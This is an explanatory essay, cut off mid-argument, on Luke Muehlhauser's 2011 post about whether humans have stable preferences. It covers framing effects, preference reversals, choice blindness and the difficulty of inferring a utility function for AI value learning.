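# Muehlhauser's "Do Humans Want Things?" and the problem of unstable preferences

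## What the 2011 post argued

"Do Humans Want Things?" is a short essay that Luke Muehlhauser published on 4 August 2011 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser was then at the Singularity Institute, which researched the safety of advanced AI. Many plans for safe AI assume that people's wants are definite enough for a machine to adopt as its goals. Muehlhauser challenged this assumption with evidence from psychology that people's choices change with the wording of the options, and evidence from neuroscience that nerve cells register many quantities only relative to a moving baseline.

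A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water might have the numbers 3, 2 and 1, though any other numbers in the same order would work as well. When outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between the numbers matter too. In the expected utility model, a rational person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman contrasted this model with people's actual choices in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The model rests on axioms such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). If a person's choices obey the axioms, an observer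 can describe them with a utility function, regardless of how she makes them.

Muehlhauser had a practical reason to ask whether humans want things. In April 2011 he had opened a series on the nature of morality with *Heading Toward*, where he promised to finish with what it meant for "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals are good for people. A programmer can copy a person's utility function into a machine only if the person has one. Value extrapolation, working out what a person would want with more knowledge and reflection, also has to start from some existing wants.

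Preferences can fail to be stable in at least four ways. They can depend on how the options are described, which psychologists call a framing effect. They can depend on how a person has to answer, for instance by picking one of two bets or by pricing each. People can misreport them, as they do in choice blindness experiments when they defend a choice they never made. And they can change over time, as in Tversky and Kahneman's example of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens would change his mind. Misreporting is the mildest of these problems for someone who designs an AI, since the person may still have a stable preference. If the choice depends on the description, there may be no stable preference. All the psychological evidence in the 2011 post is about framing effects.

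### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between programs A and B. Another group of 155 read the same story and chose between C and D.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: 200 people will be saved (72% chose it) | B: 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that no one will (28%) |
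| Lives lost | C: 400 people will die (22%) | D: 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will (78%) |

A and C are the same program described in two ways, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are also the same program. Preferring A to B requires *u*(200) to be greater than ⅓*u*(600) + ⅔*u*(0), where *u*(*n*) is the utility of *n* survivors. Preferring D to C requires it to be smaller, so no utility function over survivors allows both preferences.

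Each student saw only one wording, so no student openly contradicted herself. But if the two groups were alike, the gap between 72% and 22% means at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the shift with prospect theory, their own account of choice under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. A square root is enough to show the effect. Under the first wording the reference point is 600 deaths: saving 200 for sure is worth √200, about 14.1, while the gamble is worth ⅓√600, about 8.2. Under the second the reference point is no deaths: 400 sure deaths count as −√400, or −20, and the gamble as −⅔√600, about −16.3. The sure option wins the first comparison and loses the second. (The full theory also gives losses more weight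 than gains, and replaces probabilities with subjective weights.)

One LessWrong reader wondered whether talk of death was doing the work. It was not, or not alone, because the 1981 paper has similar results about money. In one problem 88% of respondents who imagined losing a $10 bill on the way to the theatre would still buy a $10 ticket, against 46% of those who imagined losing a ticket that had cost them $10. In another, people made two choices side by side:

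- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Of the participants, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, and so is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to a new group of 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

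That last result is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes to make human preferences consistent, since everyone who saw the combined options agreed on the answer. The disease problem has no such answer. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people would wish their preferences not to depend on the frame, but that in this case it is not obvious which of the two preferences they should give up. They observed that theories of rational choice assume a person who carefully asks "What do I really want?" will arrive at coherent preferences, and they doubted this. Muehlhauser had a very similar doubt, which he expressed as a worry that an AI might bring about one state of the world over another because of how someone phrased the options, which surely nobody wants.

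The effect is well established, with hundreds of papers reporting it according to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, but its meaning is more open to dispute. As *Communicating numeric quantities in context* explains, someone who chooses A over B must also choose C over D only if they see A and C as the same program, so the charge of incoherence depends on that. The psychologist David Mandel argued, in a paper dated 2014 but circulating in 2013, that many people do not see them that way. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, and in ordinary English a bare number often means "at least" that number. If at least 200 will live, program A looks better than the gamble, and if at least 400 will die, program C looks worse, so choosing A and D is quite sensible.

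Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 26% when it was described as 400 people dying. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each condition, the drop could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.293). Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the procedure in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the "exactly" version in his classes for years. Among his latest 250 students, 63% chose the sure option when it saved 200 people, and 25% when it let 400 die.

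Mandel's better evidence comes from another experiment, in which the framing effect appeared among participants who took the number to mean "at least" and vanished among those who took it as exact. This is evidence against the standard view, but participants weren't randomly assigned to these readings, and people who read numbers as exact may also reason more carefully about them. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a later replication, still found the effect. Reading the number as "at least" probably enlarges the effect for some people, but it doesn't account for all of it.

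*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* raises a different reservation, that people who break a rule of rationality in a contrived experiment do not necessarily choose badly in ordinary life. That seems right, but it is of limited help to a designer who wants to copy someone's preferences. The designer needs that person's answers to be consistent, and answers can be inconsistent without being harmful. The paper also notes that framing effects change when the outcomes have low probabilities or appear as percentages, so no single correction will remove them.

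### Light, firing rates and value

Muehlhauser took his second argument, and the outline of the post, from *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*, a 2010 book by the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher. A man in blue jeans and a green shirt looks the same in a windowless room as he does on a park bench in full sun. Yet each square centimetre of his clothes sends out about 10¹⁷ photons a second indoors and about 10²³ in the sun, a million times as many. The rods and cones of the retina average the light around them and pass on only departures from that average, so the absolute intensity never reaches the rest of the nervous system.

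This is reference-dependent encoding, in which neurons signal how far a quantity lies from a reference point rather than how large it is. The other senses work similarly. People stop feeling their clothes soon after dressing, and how salty food tastes depends on the sodium already in the blood. Glimcher concluded that no part of the nervous system encodes the objective value of anything we consume. Muehlhauser added that neurons involved in valuing and choosing, in the parietal cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes), also encode value relative to a reference point. He was less sure about other regions, though Glimcher had told him he expected much the same there.

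Encoding value relative to the available options does not by itself make preferences unstable. Suppose a neuron can fire at most 50 times a second and spreads that range over the values on offer, which neuroscientists call range adaptation. Three drinks are worth 1, 2 and 4 units to a monkey. If 4 is the most the monkey can get, the neuron fires at 12.5, 25 and 50 spikes a second. If the experimenter adds a drink worth 10, the same three drinks produce 5, 10 and 20. Every rate falls, but the order stays the same. Choices between gambles also stay the same, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number multiplies every expected utility by that number.

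Range adaptation can make preferences inconsistent, but only when the brain compares signals across settings. The drink worth 2 produced 25 spikes in the first setting, and the drink worth 4 produced 20 in the second. A brain that stored the raw rates but not the range for each setting would rank the worse drink higher.

Recordings from monkeys fit the milder reading. One commenter cited the neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who let monkeys choose between juices, inferred from their choices how much they valued each juice, and varied the range of values from session to session. Within each session, the firing of orbitofrontal neurons rose linearly with value. The commenter took this as evidence that the neurons encode value without a reference point, but Padoa-Schioppa called the encoding "range-adapting", meaning that its scale changes with the range of values. Because firing still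 rises with value, it preserves the order of the options, and a preference is an ordering of options.

In *The Neuroscience of Desire*, a post from earlier in 2011, Muehlhauser wrote that the brain areas that assess value encode it in absolute and therefore transitive form. Separate areas, he wrote, rescale these values just before a choice to increase the differences between the available options. "Absolute" here means independent of the other options, not a direct measure of physical quantities such as photons or volts, so the two posts do not flatly contradict each other. Still, the earlier post gives the impression that the brain holds a fairly orderly ranking, at least until the rescaling.

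### The question and the replies

Philosophers have traditionally held that people desire states of affairs. On this view, a desire for tea is a desire that one drink some tea. Muehlhauser quoted the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) for the view, then asked in what sense humans want objective states of affairs at all. He compared humans to the machine in another LessWrong essay, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. The machine fires a laser at whatever appears blue. Its program contains no goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world, though onlookers may say it wants to.

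He did not lay the argument out in steps. A fair reconstruction might run:

1. If a person wants a state of affairs, then something in her choices or her brain attaches value to that state, however anyone describes it.
2. Her choices often depend on the description.
3. Her neurons encode value only relative to a reference point.
4. So it is unclear in what sense she wants the state of affairs.

The first step relies on a theory of desire, and the relevance of the other steps depends on which theory is used. According to the theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to act in whatever ways one believes will bring it about. On this theory, step 2 is highly relevant, because a disposition that changes with the wording is hard to match to one outcome, but step 3 is irrelevant. A rival theory holds that to desire something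 is to use representations of it to drive learning from reward. Neurons do matter on that theory, but the thing represented might be tea or world peace, and how the retina measures light has little to do with either.

Commenters pressed Muehlhauser on this last point. One said he cared very much whether he had $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank and whether his wife loved him, although he could sense neither directly. He asked why people should be able to value only what they sense directly. Muehlhauser agreed that people do value such things, but said the puzzle was how they could if the brain does not encode value for them. The post, however, had shown only that one early stage of sensation discards absolute intensity, not that the brain fails to encode value for a bank balance. In response to the comments, Muehlhauser narrowed his wording from the objective properties of stimuli to their objective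 intensities, and acknowledged that a model of the world might carry value in some other way.

Another reader thought vision was a strange example, because there the brain correctly discards irrelevant changes in lighting and keeps the colour of the shirt. In a framing effect, the brain fails to discard something irrelevant. Muehlhauser replied that the discarded information is sometimes relevant, and gave the example of a neurological disorder that a 140-volt shock would cure. A brain able to value only stimuli could not value that shock as such, because it receives no information about the voltage. The example assumes that brains value only stimuli, which Muehlhauser did not believe. A patient who has heard about the cure can want it without having a nerve that measures volts. Muehlhauser agreed that framing was the more important of his two findings, and he changed his text to call the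 neural finding a "constraint" on theories of human values instead of a "problem".

A third reader suggested that if the brain records changes in value, adding them up should recover the level of value, apart from an unknown starting point. This would work if the changes were consistent, but the same reader noted that it fails if they form a cycle and the equations have more than one solution.

Vladimir Nesov, a regular LessWrong contributor, objected that words like "motivation" and "want" suggest what a person ought to pursue, which a description of behaviour cannot settle. Someone's usual behaviour may be poor, and she could improve it by acting more often in ways that are now rare, so that her choices depended on facts that currently don't affect them. Muehlhauser answered that he was using the words purely to describe, as neuroscientists do, and that he meant to apply the descriptive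 facts later to questions of what humans or an AI should do. Nesov accepted the clarification but remained deeply sceptical that such facts would help with Friendly AI. The framing evidence strengthens his point. Even if a complete description of someone's brain predicted that she would pick A under one wording and D under the other, it would not determine which program an AI should carry out.

The neural argument does little by itself to show that human wants are unstable. The disease problem does show instability, but of a narrower kind than the post's title suggests. In prospect theory, more survivors are better than fewer under either wording, so someone who picks both A and D can still rank 600 survivors above 200, and 200 above none. The wording changes how much risk she will accept for a chance at the better outcome. One commenter made a similar point in general terms, writing that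 perhaps people do not want specific things consistently, but it is premature to conclude that they do not want things.

Muehlhauser did not draw that conclusion either. He ended with his question, promised a later post on how brains do and do not encode value for states of affairs, and invited readers to work on an answer in the meantime. On 19 August he published a long survey of the neuroscience of human motivation. He later suggested that humans might have a hidden utility function after all.

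## Preference reversals and choice blindness

People often cite two other findings as evidence that people lack stable preferences, though neither is in Muehlhauser's 2011 post. A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Yudkowsky (2008) had already mentioned reversals in passing in *Allais Malaise*, now on LessWrong. Choice blindness occurs when someone doesn't notice that the option they chose has been swapped for the one they rejected. It entered the discussion when Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used it in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* as evidence that people don't know their own desires well enough to specify them for a machine.

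No single student contradicted herself in the disease problem, but in a preference reversal one person does.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted reversals before they went looking for them. They had found that people choose between bets mainly by the chances of winning and losing, but price bets mainly by the amounts at stake. It should therefore be possible to build a pair of bets that pulls the two answers apart. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired safe bets with long shots of about the same expected value (the average payoff over many plays). One pair was:

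- a safe bet, with a 35/36 chance to win 400 points and a 1/36 chance to lose 100;
- a long shot, with an 11/36 chance to win 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance to lose 150.

The safe bet is worth an average of (35 × 400 − 100)/36, or about 386 points, and the long shot is worth an average of (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150)/36, or about 385. If a point is worth one cent, the averages are $3.86 and $3.85.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. No one actually gambled. The students picked the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had picked the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

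Indifference between the bets doesn't seem to explain the reversals. The students had rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safe bet, the ratings averaged 3.10 if their later prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 if the prices agreed with it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic used algebra to show that carelessness, though a better explanation, doesn't fit their results. Let *p* be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that he sometimes makes mistakes when choosing and sometimes when pricing. The results of their three experiments then require *p*(1 − *p*) to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can't exceed 0.25. Setting *p* to ½ gives the closest fit, but then mistakes should produce both kinds of reversal equally often. In the first experiment, the predicted kind made up 42.5% of the answers and the opposite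 kind 3.1%.

The third experiment had only 14 participants, but they played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made every choice and named every price three times, and were reminded of their earlier answers before the third time. Eleven still produced the predicted reversals, and six of those did so whenever they had chosen the safe bet.

The experimenters then tried to talk these 11 out of it. In the transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made of one interview, a student had chosen the safe bet above all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. Lichtenstein took him through a series of trades:

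1. He buys the long shot from her for 550 points.
2. He swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers.
3. He sells her the safe bet for 401 points, one more than his price.

He now has no bet, as at the start, and has 149 fewer points. Economists call this a money pump, because the trader can repeat it indefinitely. The student saw the point and laughed, but couldn't find an answer he wanted to change. He said that cutting the 550 to 399 would only make him look rational, because he would not really give up the long shot for that. He also said he would still be happier playing the safe bet. Of the 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

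The student was probably too quick to accept the first trade, since 550 points was his selling price for the long shot and people usually pay less for a bet than they would demand for it. In the second experiment, where students named buying prices, they stopped overpricing the long shots and made fewer reversals. But a trader doesn't need the first trade if the student already owns the long shot. The student will swap it for the safe bet and then sell that for 401 points, even though he would have refused to sell the long shot for 549.

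### Where the reversals come from

The effect contradicts nearly every standard theory of choice, so economists had good reason to hope it was an artefact. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove or at least shrink it. It persisted, and later experimenters have found it easy to reproduce.

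A preference reversal can arise in two ways. First, a person's preferences may run in a circle. Suppose she prefers the long shot to $4.50, $4.50 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. She will price the long shot above $4.50 and the safe bet below it, and both prices will accurately reflect her preferences. Second, her preferences may be orderly, but she misreports them when asked for a price. In that case, an observer who wants to learn what she prefers can ignore her prices and rely on her choices. If her choices form a circle, the observer can't learn her ranking from them because she doesn't have one.

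Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2006), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, a paper first published in 1990, attributed perhaps 5% to 10% of preference reversals to circular preferences and most of the rest to overpricing of the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards for the odds, but not far enough. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. In their second experiment, raising the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's made people more likely to price the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55) but had no effect on which bet they chose (−0.03). One student defended his price for a long shot by saying that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted that he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

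Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) ran a more thorough test in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*. They observed that Tversky and colleagues had asked each question only once and used a few preset sums of money, so their method could miss a cycle in someone's preferences. Random error also remained a possible explanation, because people can overprice a bet with a large prize by more than one with a small prize.

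Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 people choose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. They also had them choose repeatedly between each bet and sums from £4 to £11, and inferred a higher value for a bet the more often someone took it. Finally, participants directly stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider that always started at zero. The instructions avoided any mention of prices, buying or selling.

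| | Inferred from repeated choices | Stated with the slider |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the 80% chance of £12 | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| Average value of the 25% chance of £50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| People who usually chose the safe bet but valued the long shot more | 12 | 117 |
| People who did the opposite | 1 | 1 |

So circular preferences explain very little here. Random error doesn't explain much either, because 85 of the 117 chose the safe bet all eight times while typically valuing the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay.

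People who gave a high slider value to one long shot also tended to give a high value to another, with a rank correlation of 0.915. The correlation between a long shot's slider value and the value inferred from choices about the same bet was only 0.165. Each method gives a fairly consistent ranking, but the two rankings differ, and Loomes and Pogrebna declined to call either the true one. An AI that learned from people's choices could therefore pursue different things from an AI that learned from their valuations, even if both had stable targets.

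### Swapped photographs

In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down, handed over the chosen one and asked why they had chosen it. Sometimes, by sleight of hand, he handed over the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu 2026), which repeated the trick with people who rate AI answers. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Muehlhauser and Helm mention participants who said they liked a woman's smile when they had picked a woman with a solemn face.

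Muehlhauser and Helm took this, with other research, to suggest that we know our own desires as we know other people's, by inference and often wrongly. The experiment supports part of that, because the invented reasons show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of what caused a choice. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had earlier shown the same thing without sleight of hand. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings, and people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. People explained their choice by nonexistent differences in the stockings, and no one mentioned position.

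A participant who misses a swap still pointed at one face, and the trick doesn't show that she would have pointed at the other if asked again a minute later. Her memory of the choice, or her attention to the photograph in her hand, failed first. Both are more likely to fail when she likes the two faces about equally and has no reason to care which one she gets.

This is harder to say about moral opinions. In 2012 Lars Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people rate how far they agreed with moral statements, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of some statements while leaving the ratings in place. Wu reports that participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes at the time, well above the rate for faces. This fits the idea that firmer views are harder to swap, though the two procedures also differed in other ways. Still, many people defended the reverse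 of a position they had just taken on a contested issue.

Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that swapping the faces also influenced later choices, with people coming to favour the face they wrongly believed they had picked. In a related experiment, reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. These results bear more directly on unstable preferences than the original experiment does, because here a false belief about a past choice changed the preference itself.

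Srivastava and Schrater's model in *Learning What to Want* (2015) may explain this, although they did not design it for choice blindness. In their model, people remember which options were acceptable in which situations instead of storing values. They give more weight to situations that resemble the present one and choose whatever is most likely to be acceptable now. If this is roughly right, a false memory of having chosen something would affect later choices in the same way as a true one.

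Research from 2025 on pupil size suggests that some people who report nothing unusual have registered the swap. They may be unsure of what they saw, or reluctant to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. If they did register it, the 13% detection figure is too low, and the original experiments overstate how blind people are to their own choices. But unreported doubts would not explain why some participants later favour the swapped face.

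### Constructed or discovered preferences

Slovic came to think that people construct many of their preferences when asked about them, rather than retrieving them from memory. If so, the way a question is asked helps shape the preference, which would explain why the prices people give can conflict with their choices. Charles Plott, the economist who had tried to make reversals disappear, proposed instead that people discover their preferences. On his view, people have consistent preferences, but their first answers to unfamiliar questions are poor guides to them, and they need practice, feedback and real stakes to find out what they want.

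If Plott is right, experience should reduce reversals. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic took their bets to a Las Vegas casino, where experienced gamblers played for real money. The gamblers also reversed their preferences, on both favourable and losing bets. This counts against the idea that only bored students do so, but it does not fully test Plott's claim, because gamblers have plenty of practice at choosing bets but almost none at naming a selling price for them.

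Loomes and Pogrebna gave participants more practice at both choosing and valuing, with direct valuations scattered among well over a hundred choices, and the two kinds of answer still differed widely. But participants got no feedback during the experiment, because the experimenters played out only one question, at the end.

In 1996 James Cox and David Grether had people bid for such bets in repeated auctions, announcing the price after each round. The usual lopsided pattern of reversals appeared at first but had largely disappeared after several rounds. This result supports Plott's view, but it has another explanation. People who see the going price can move their bids towards it, which makes their bids look more consistent even if they have learned nothing about their own tastes. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to check whether people settle on the same values in markets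 with different prices.

I think this evidence favours Slovic on unfamiliar questions and leaves the matter open on familiar ones. Few of the outcomes an AI might bring about have markets in which people could gain experience choosing among them.

Neither reversals nor choice blindness shows that people lack preferences between very unequal outcomes. Loomes and Pogrebna ran another experiment, with 101 people, in which the safe bet was a 70% chance of £15 and the long shot paid £40. When the long shot had a 15% chance of winning, people chose the safe bet 98.5% of the time. As that chance rose to 55%, the share of safe choices fell steadily to 17.8%. In a 1951 experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found the same pattern within individuals by repeatedly offering them a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize that varied. One participant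 always refused when the prize was 7 cents or less and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, he accepted more often as the prize rose, but he gave different answers to the same offer on different days.

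## Recovering a utility function from inconsistent choices

Mosteller and Nogee's gambler wavered only over middling prizes, so an observer could say he had a fixed preference but applied it unreliably. If all inconsistency were like his, an AI could recover a person's utility function by averaging out the errors. Muehlhauser hoped instead to find a consistent utility function in one part of the brain and attribute the inconsistency to the rest. Other researchers try to infer people's goals and biases together. All three methods require assumptions about which choices are mistakes, because this can't be determined from the choices alone.

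### Inconsistency as random error

Muehlhauser and Helm credit Nielsen and Jensen (2004) with the first practical algorithms for learning a utility function from inconsistent choices. Nielsen and Jensen interpreted the inconsistencies as random departures from a true utility function. The usual formula for this idea gives the probability that someone chooses option *a* as

P(*a*) = exp(β*R*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*R*(*b*)),

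where the sum covers every available option *b*. *R* is the reward function, the numbers that say how good each action or state is for the person, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost never errs. With only two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is β(*R*(A) − *R*(B)). People should therefore waver between options of similar value and rarely make a mistake when one is much better, which is how the gambler behaved.

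The disease problem doesn't fit the formula. When the wording mentioned lives saved, 72% chose the sure program, so the log-odds were ln(72/28), or about +0.94. When it mentioned deaths, 22% did, and the log-odds were about −1.27. The programs were the same under both wordings, so the formula allows only one utility difference, which can't be both positive and negative. An algorithm that pooled the two groups would find that 47% chose the sure program and conclude that people hardly care which program goes ahead, even though neither group looked indifferent.

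These percentages describe groups rather than one person's choices, but differences between students don't make the model fit them. If the wording made no difference, two similar groups would choose the sure program about equally often. A programmer could make the formula fit by giving A and C separate rewards, but the rewards would then depend on how the programs are described rather than on how many people survive.

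Even when people do err at random, their behaviour doesn't fully determine their reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the proof that behaviour determines rewards only up to a "shaping" term. Suppose a commuter's reward function includes a bonus for turning into the road to the station and an equal penalty for leaving the station. The two cancel, so she takes the same route as she would without them. But if the council reroutes the road, an AI that had learned the version with the bonus might send her up and down it for no benefit. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the world stays the same, but an AI's own actions might well change it.

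### The hidden utility function

Muehlhauser and Helm proposed a different explanation for inconsistent choices. Perhaps several systems in the brain value the options and disagree, and a person who understood her own brain would endorse only one of them. Researchers could then extract her utility function from that system and use neuroscience to predict when the others overrule it. Muehlhauser took the idea from a 2011 review by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who distinguished three systems:

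- The model-based system works out where each action would lead and values the outcome.
- The model-free system stores how well each action has paid off in the past, but not what the payoff was.
- The Pavlovian system has built-in tendencies to approach things like food and to withdraw from things like pain.

In Dayan's example, an animal learns to press a lever for cheese, and then someone poisons the cheese. The model-based system can predict that pressing the lever now leads to poison. The model-free system still favours the lever, because it learned the value of pressing when the cheese was good and did not record that the value came from the cheese. The Pavlovian system can be just as insensitive to consequences, making animals approach food even when an experimenter has arranged for it to recede as they approach and come closer if they back away.

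Muehlhauser thought he might, on reflection, accept an extrapolation of his model-based system's preferences as his own values and reject the other two systems as approximations that take less computation. He at first reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Singularity Institute, had welcomed the idea. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that he was suspicious of the answer because it was so convenient, and that he expected someone to point out that love and friendship were in the other two systems.

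Commenters on LessWrong had similar doubts. One noted that natural selection had acted only on the combined output of the three systems, so there was no reason to trust any of them alone. Another feared a world that people would want but not enjoy, since much of their enjoyment may come from instinct. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives this fear some support, because it reports that wanting and liking depend on distinct neural processes and that an intervention can suppress one without the other. A later commenter argued that the Pavlovian system is the original source of all value and that the model-based system only learns to predict it. If so, removing the Pavlovian system's contribution would leave the model-based system with nothing to pursue.

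Neuroscientists have found some evidence that the systems are separate. According to *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, experiments on rodents have disrupted goal-directed learning while leaving habit formation intact. *Motivational control of habits* links model-based control to the prefrontal cortex and the caudate nucleus, and model-free control to a circuit that includes the putamen, but describes the two systems as interacting.

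It is harder to tell which system produced a given choice. Researchers often use a two-step task, in which a first choice affects the odds of reaching each of several second choices, which lead to rewards. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look like model-based ones in such tasks. Model-free learning also doesn't correspond exactly to habit. In the experiments in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, people used model-free learning but also planned over whole sequences of actions, so what looks like one habit system may be several strategies. *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* adds that both kinds of control can influence a decision at once.

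Brain scans can now give a rough idea of who relies on habit. Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, scanned 199 people as they learned to swipe for gold and silver coins. The experimenters then made one kind of coin worthless. Some people switched to the coin that still had value, while others kept swiping for both. In the main group of 108, activity in the left posterior putamen during training predicted which people would switch with about 63% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The result held up in two further groups, but it only sorts people into two types and doesn't measure how much anyone values a coin.

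The disease problem raises a more basic difficulty for the proposal. The students had presumably never chosen between these programs before, so they had no habit to follow. A Pavlovian recoil from the word "die" may have influenced their choices, but wording also shifts choices about money. If the shift occurs while people are working out the consequences, the model-based system is inconsistent and contains no hidden utility function. Muehlhauser acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether the model-based system used anything like a coherent utility function.

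### Value extrapolation

Muehlhauser and Helm considered extracting a utility function only a preliminary step. People also have desires about their desires. In one of Muehlhauser and Helm's examples, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. They therefore recommended that an AI pursue what people would want if they knew more, had more of the desires they wish to have, and had adjusted their particular preferences and general principles until the two agreed, rather than what people want now. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this for all of humanity in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition".

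Extrapolation has advantages for a designer faced with inconsistent preferences. People sometimes drop a preference when they notice that it contradicts another, so reflection may remove contradictions the designer would otherwise have to resolve. Extrapolation also leaves room for moral progress and may bring people's desires closer together. For example, if Johnny wants to worship Jesus, Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge.

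Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledged that they did not know which extrapolation procedure to use, whose values to extrapolate, how far those values would converge, or whether a computer could run the process without doing unacceptable harm. They also asked how anyone could extract a coherent set of values from the brain. Extrapolation needs such a set to start from, so at least part of the problem must be solved before it can begin.

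Sotala thinks a utility function would not be enough to start from, because it records what someone prefers but not why. Under American law, a landowner once also owned the air above his land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed. This revision seems sensible, because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. But a ranking that only places unlimited ownership above limited ownership doesn't show that this preference should be revised once aeroplanes exist.

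Reflection may also fail to lead to a single answer. Someone who sees both wordings of the disease problem could settle on either program. If her choice depends on which wording she saw first, the extrapolation procedure has helped create the value it was meant to measure.

### Inferring goals and biases together

In a test called Less Is More, a child points to one of two trays of treats, knowing that she will get the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so receive the tray with two. An algorithm that assumed they were choosing well would infer that they wanted fewer treats. To avoid this mistake, it needs a model of the planner, which is the process (including any biases) that turns a person's goals into actions.

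Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), which cites Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, asks whether an observer could infer the planner as well. It makes the task easier by assuming that the observer already knows the person's policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* explain the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

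Their first theorem is that any reward function can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. To prove it in one line, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Less trivial planners cause the same problem. If someone chooses the sure program when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about deaths, at least three explanations fit her choices.

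| Reward function | Planner | What an AI with this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors are good | Tries to save lives, but the wording sways it | Save lives |
| Matching the choice to the wording is good: sure program for "saved", gamble for "die" | Makes no mistakes | Match programs to wordings, however many people die |
| Deaths are good | Pursues the opposite of its goal, and the wording sways it | Let people die |

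Watching the person for longer would not help, because each explanation can be extended to everything she does. If she rescued a stranger from a river, then under the third explanation the rescue would be another failure to bring about a death.

Most people would dismiss that explanation as absurdly contrived, and scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argued as follows:

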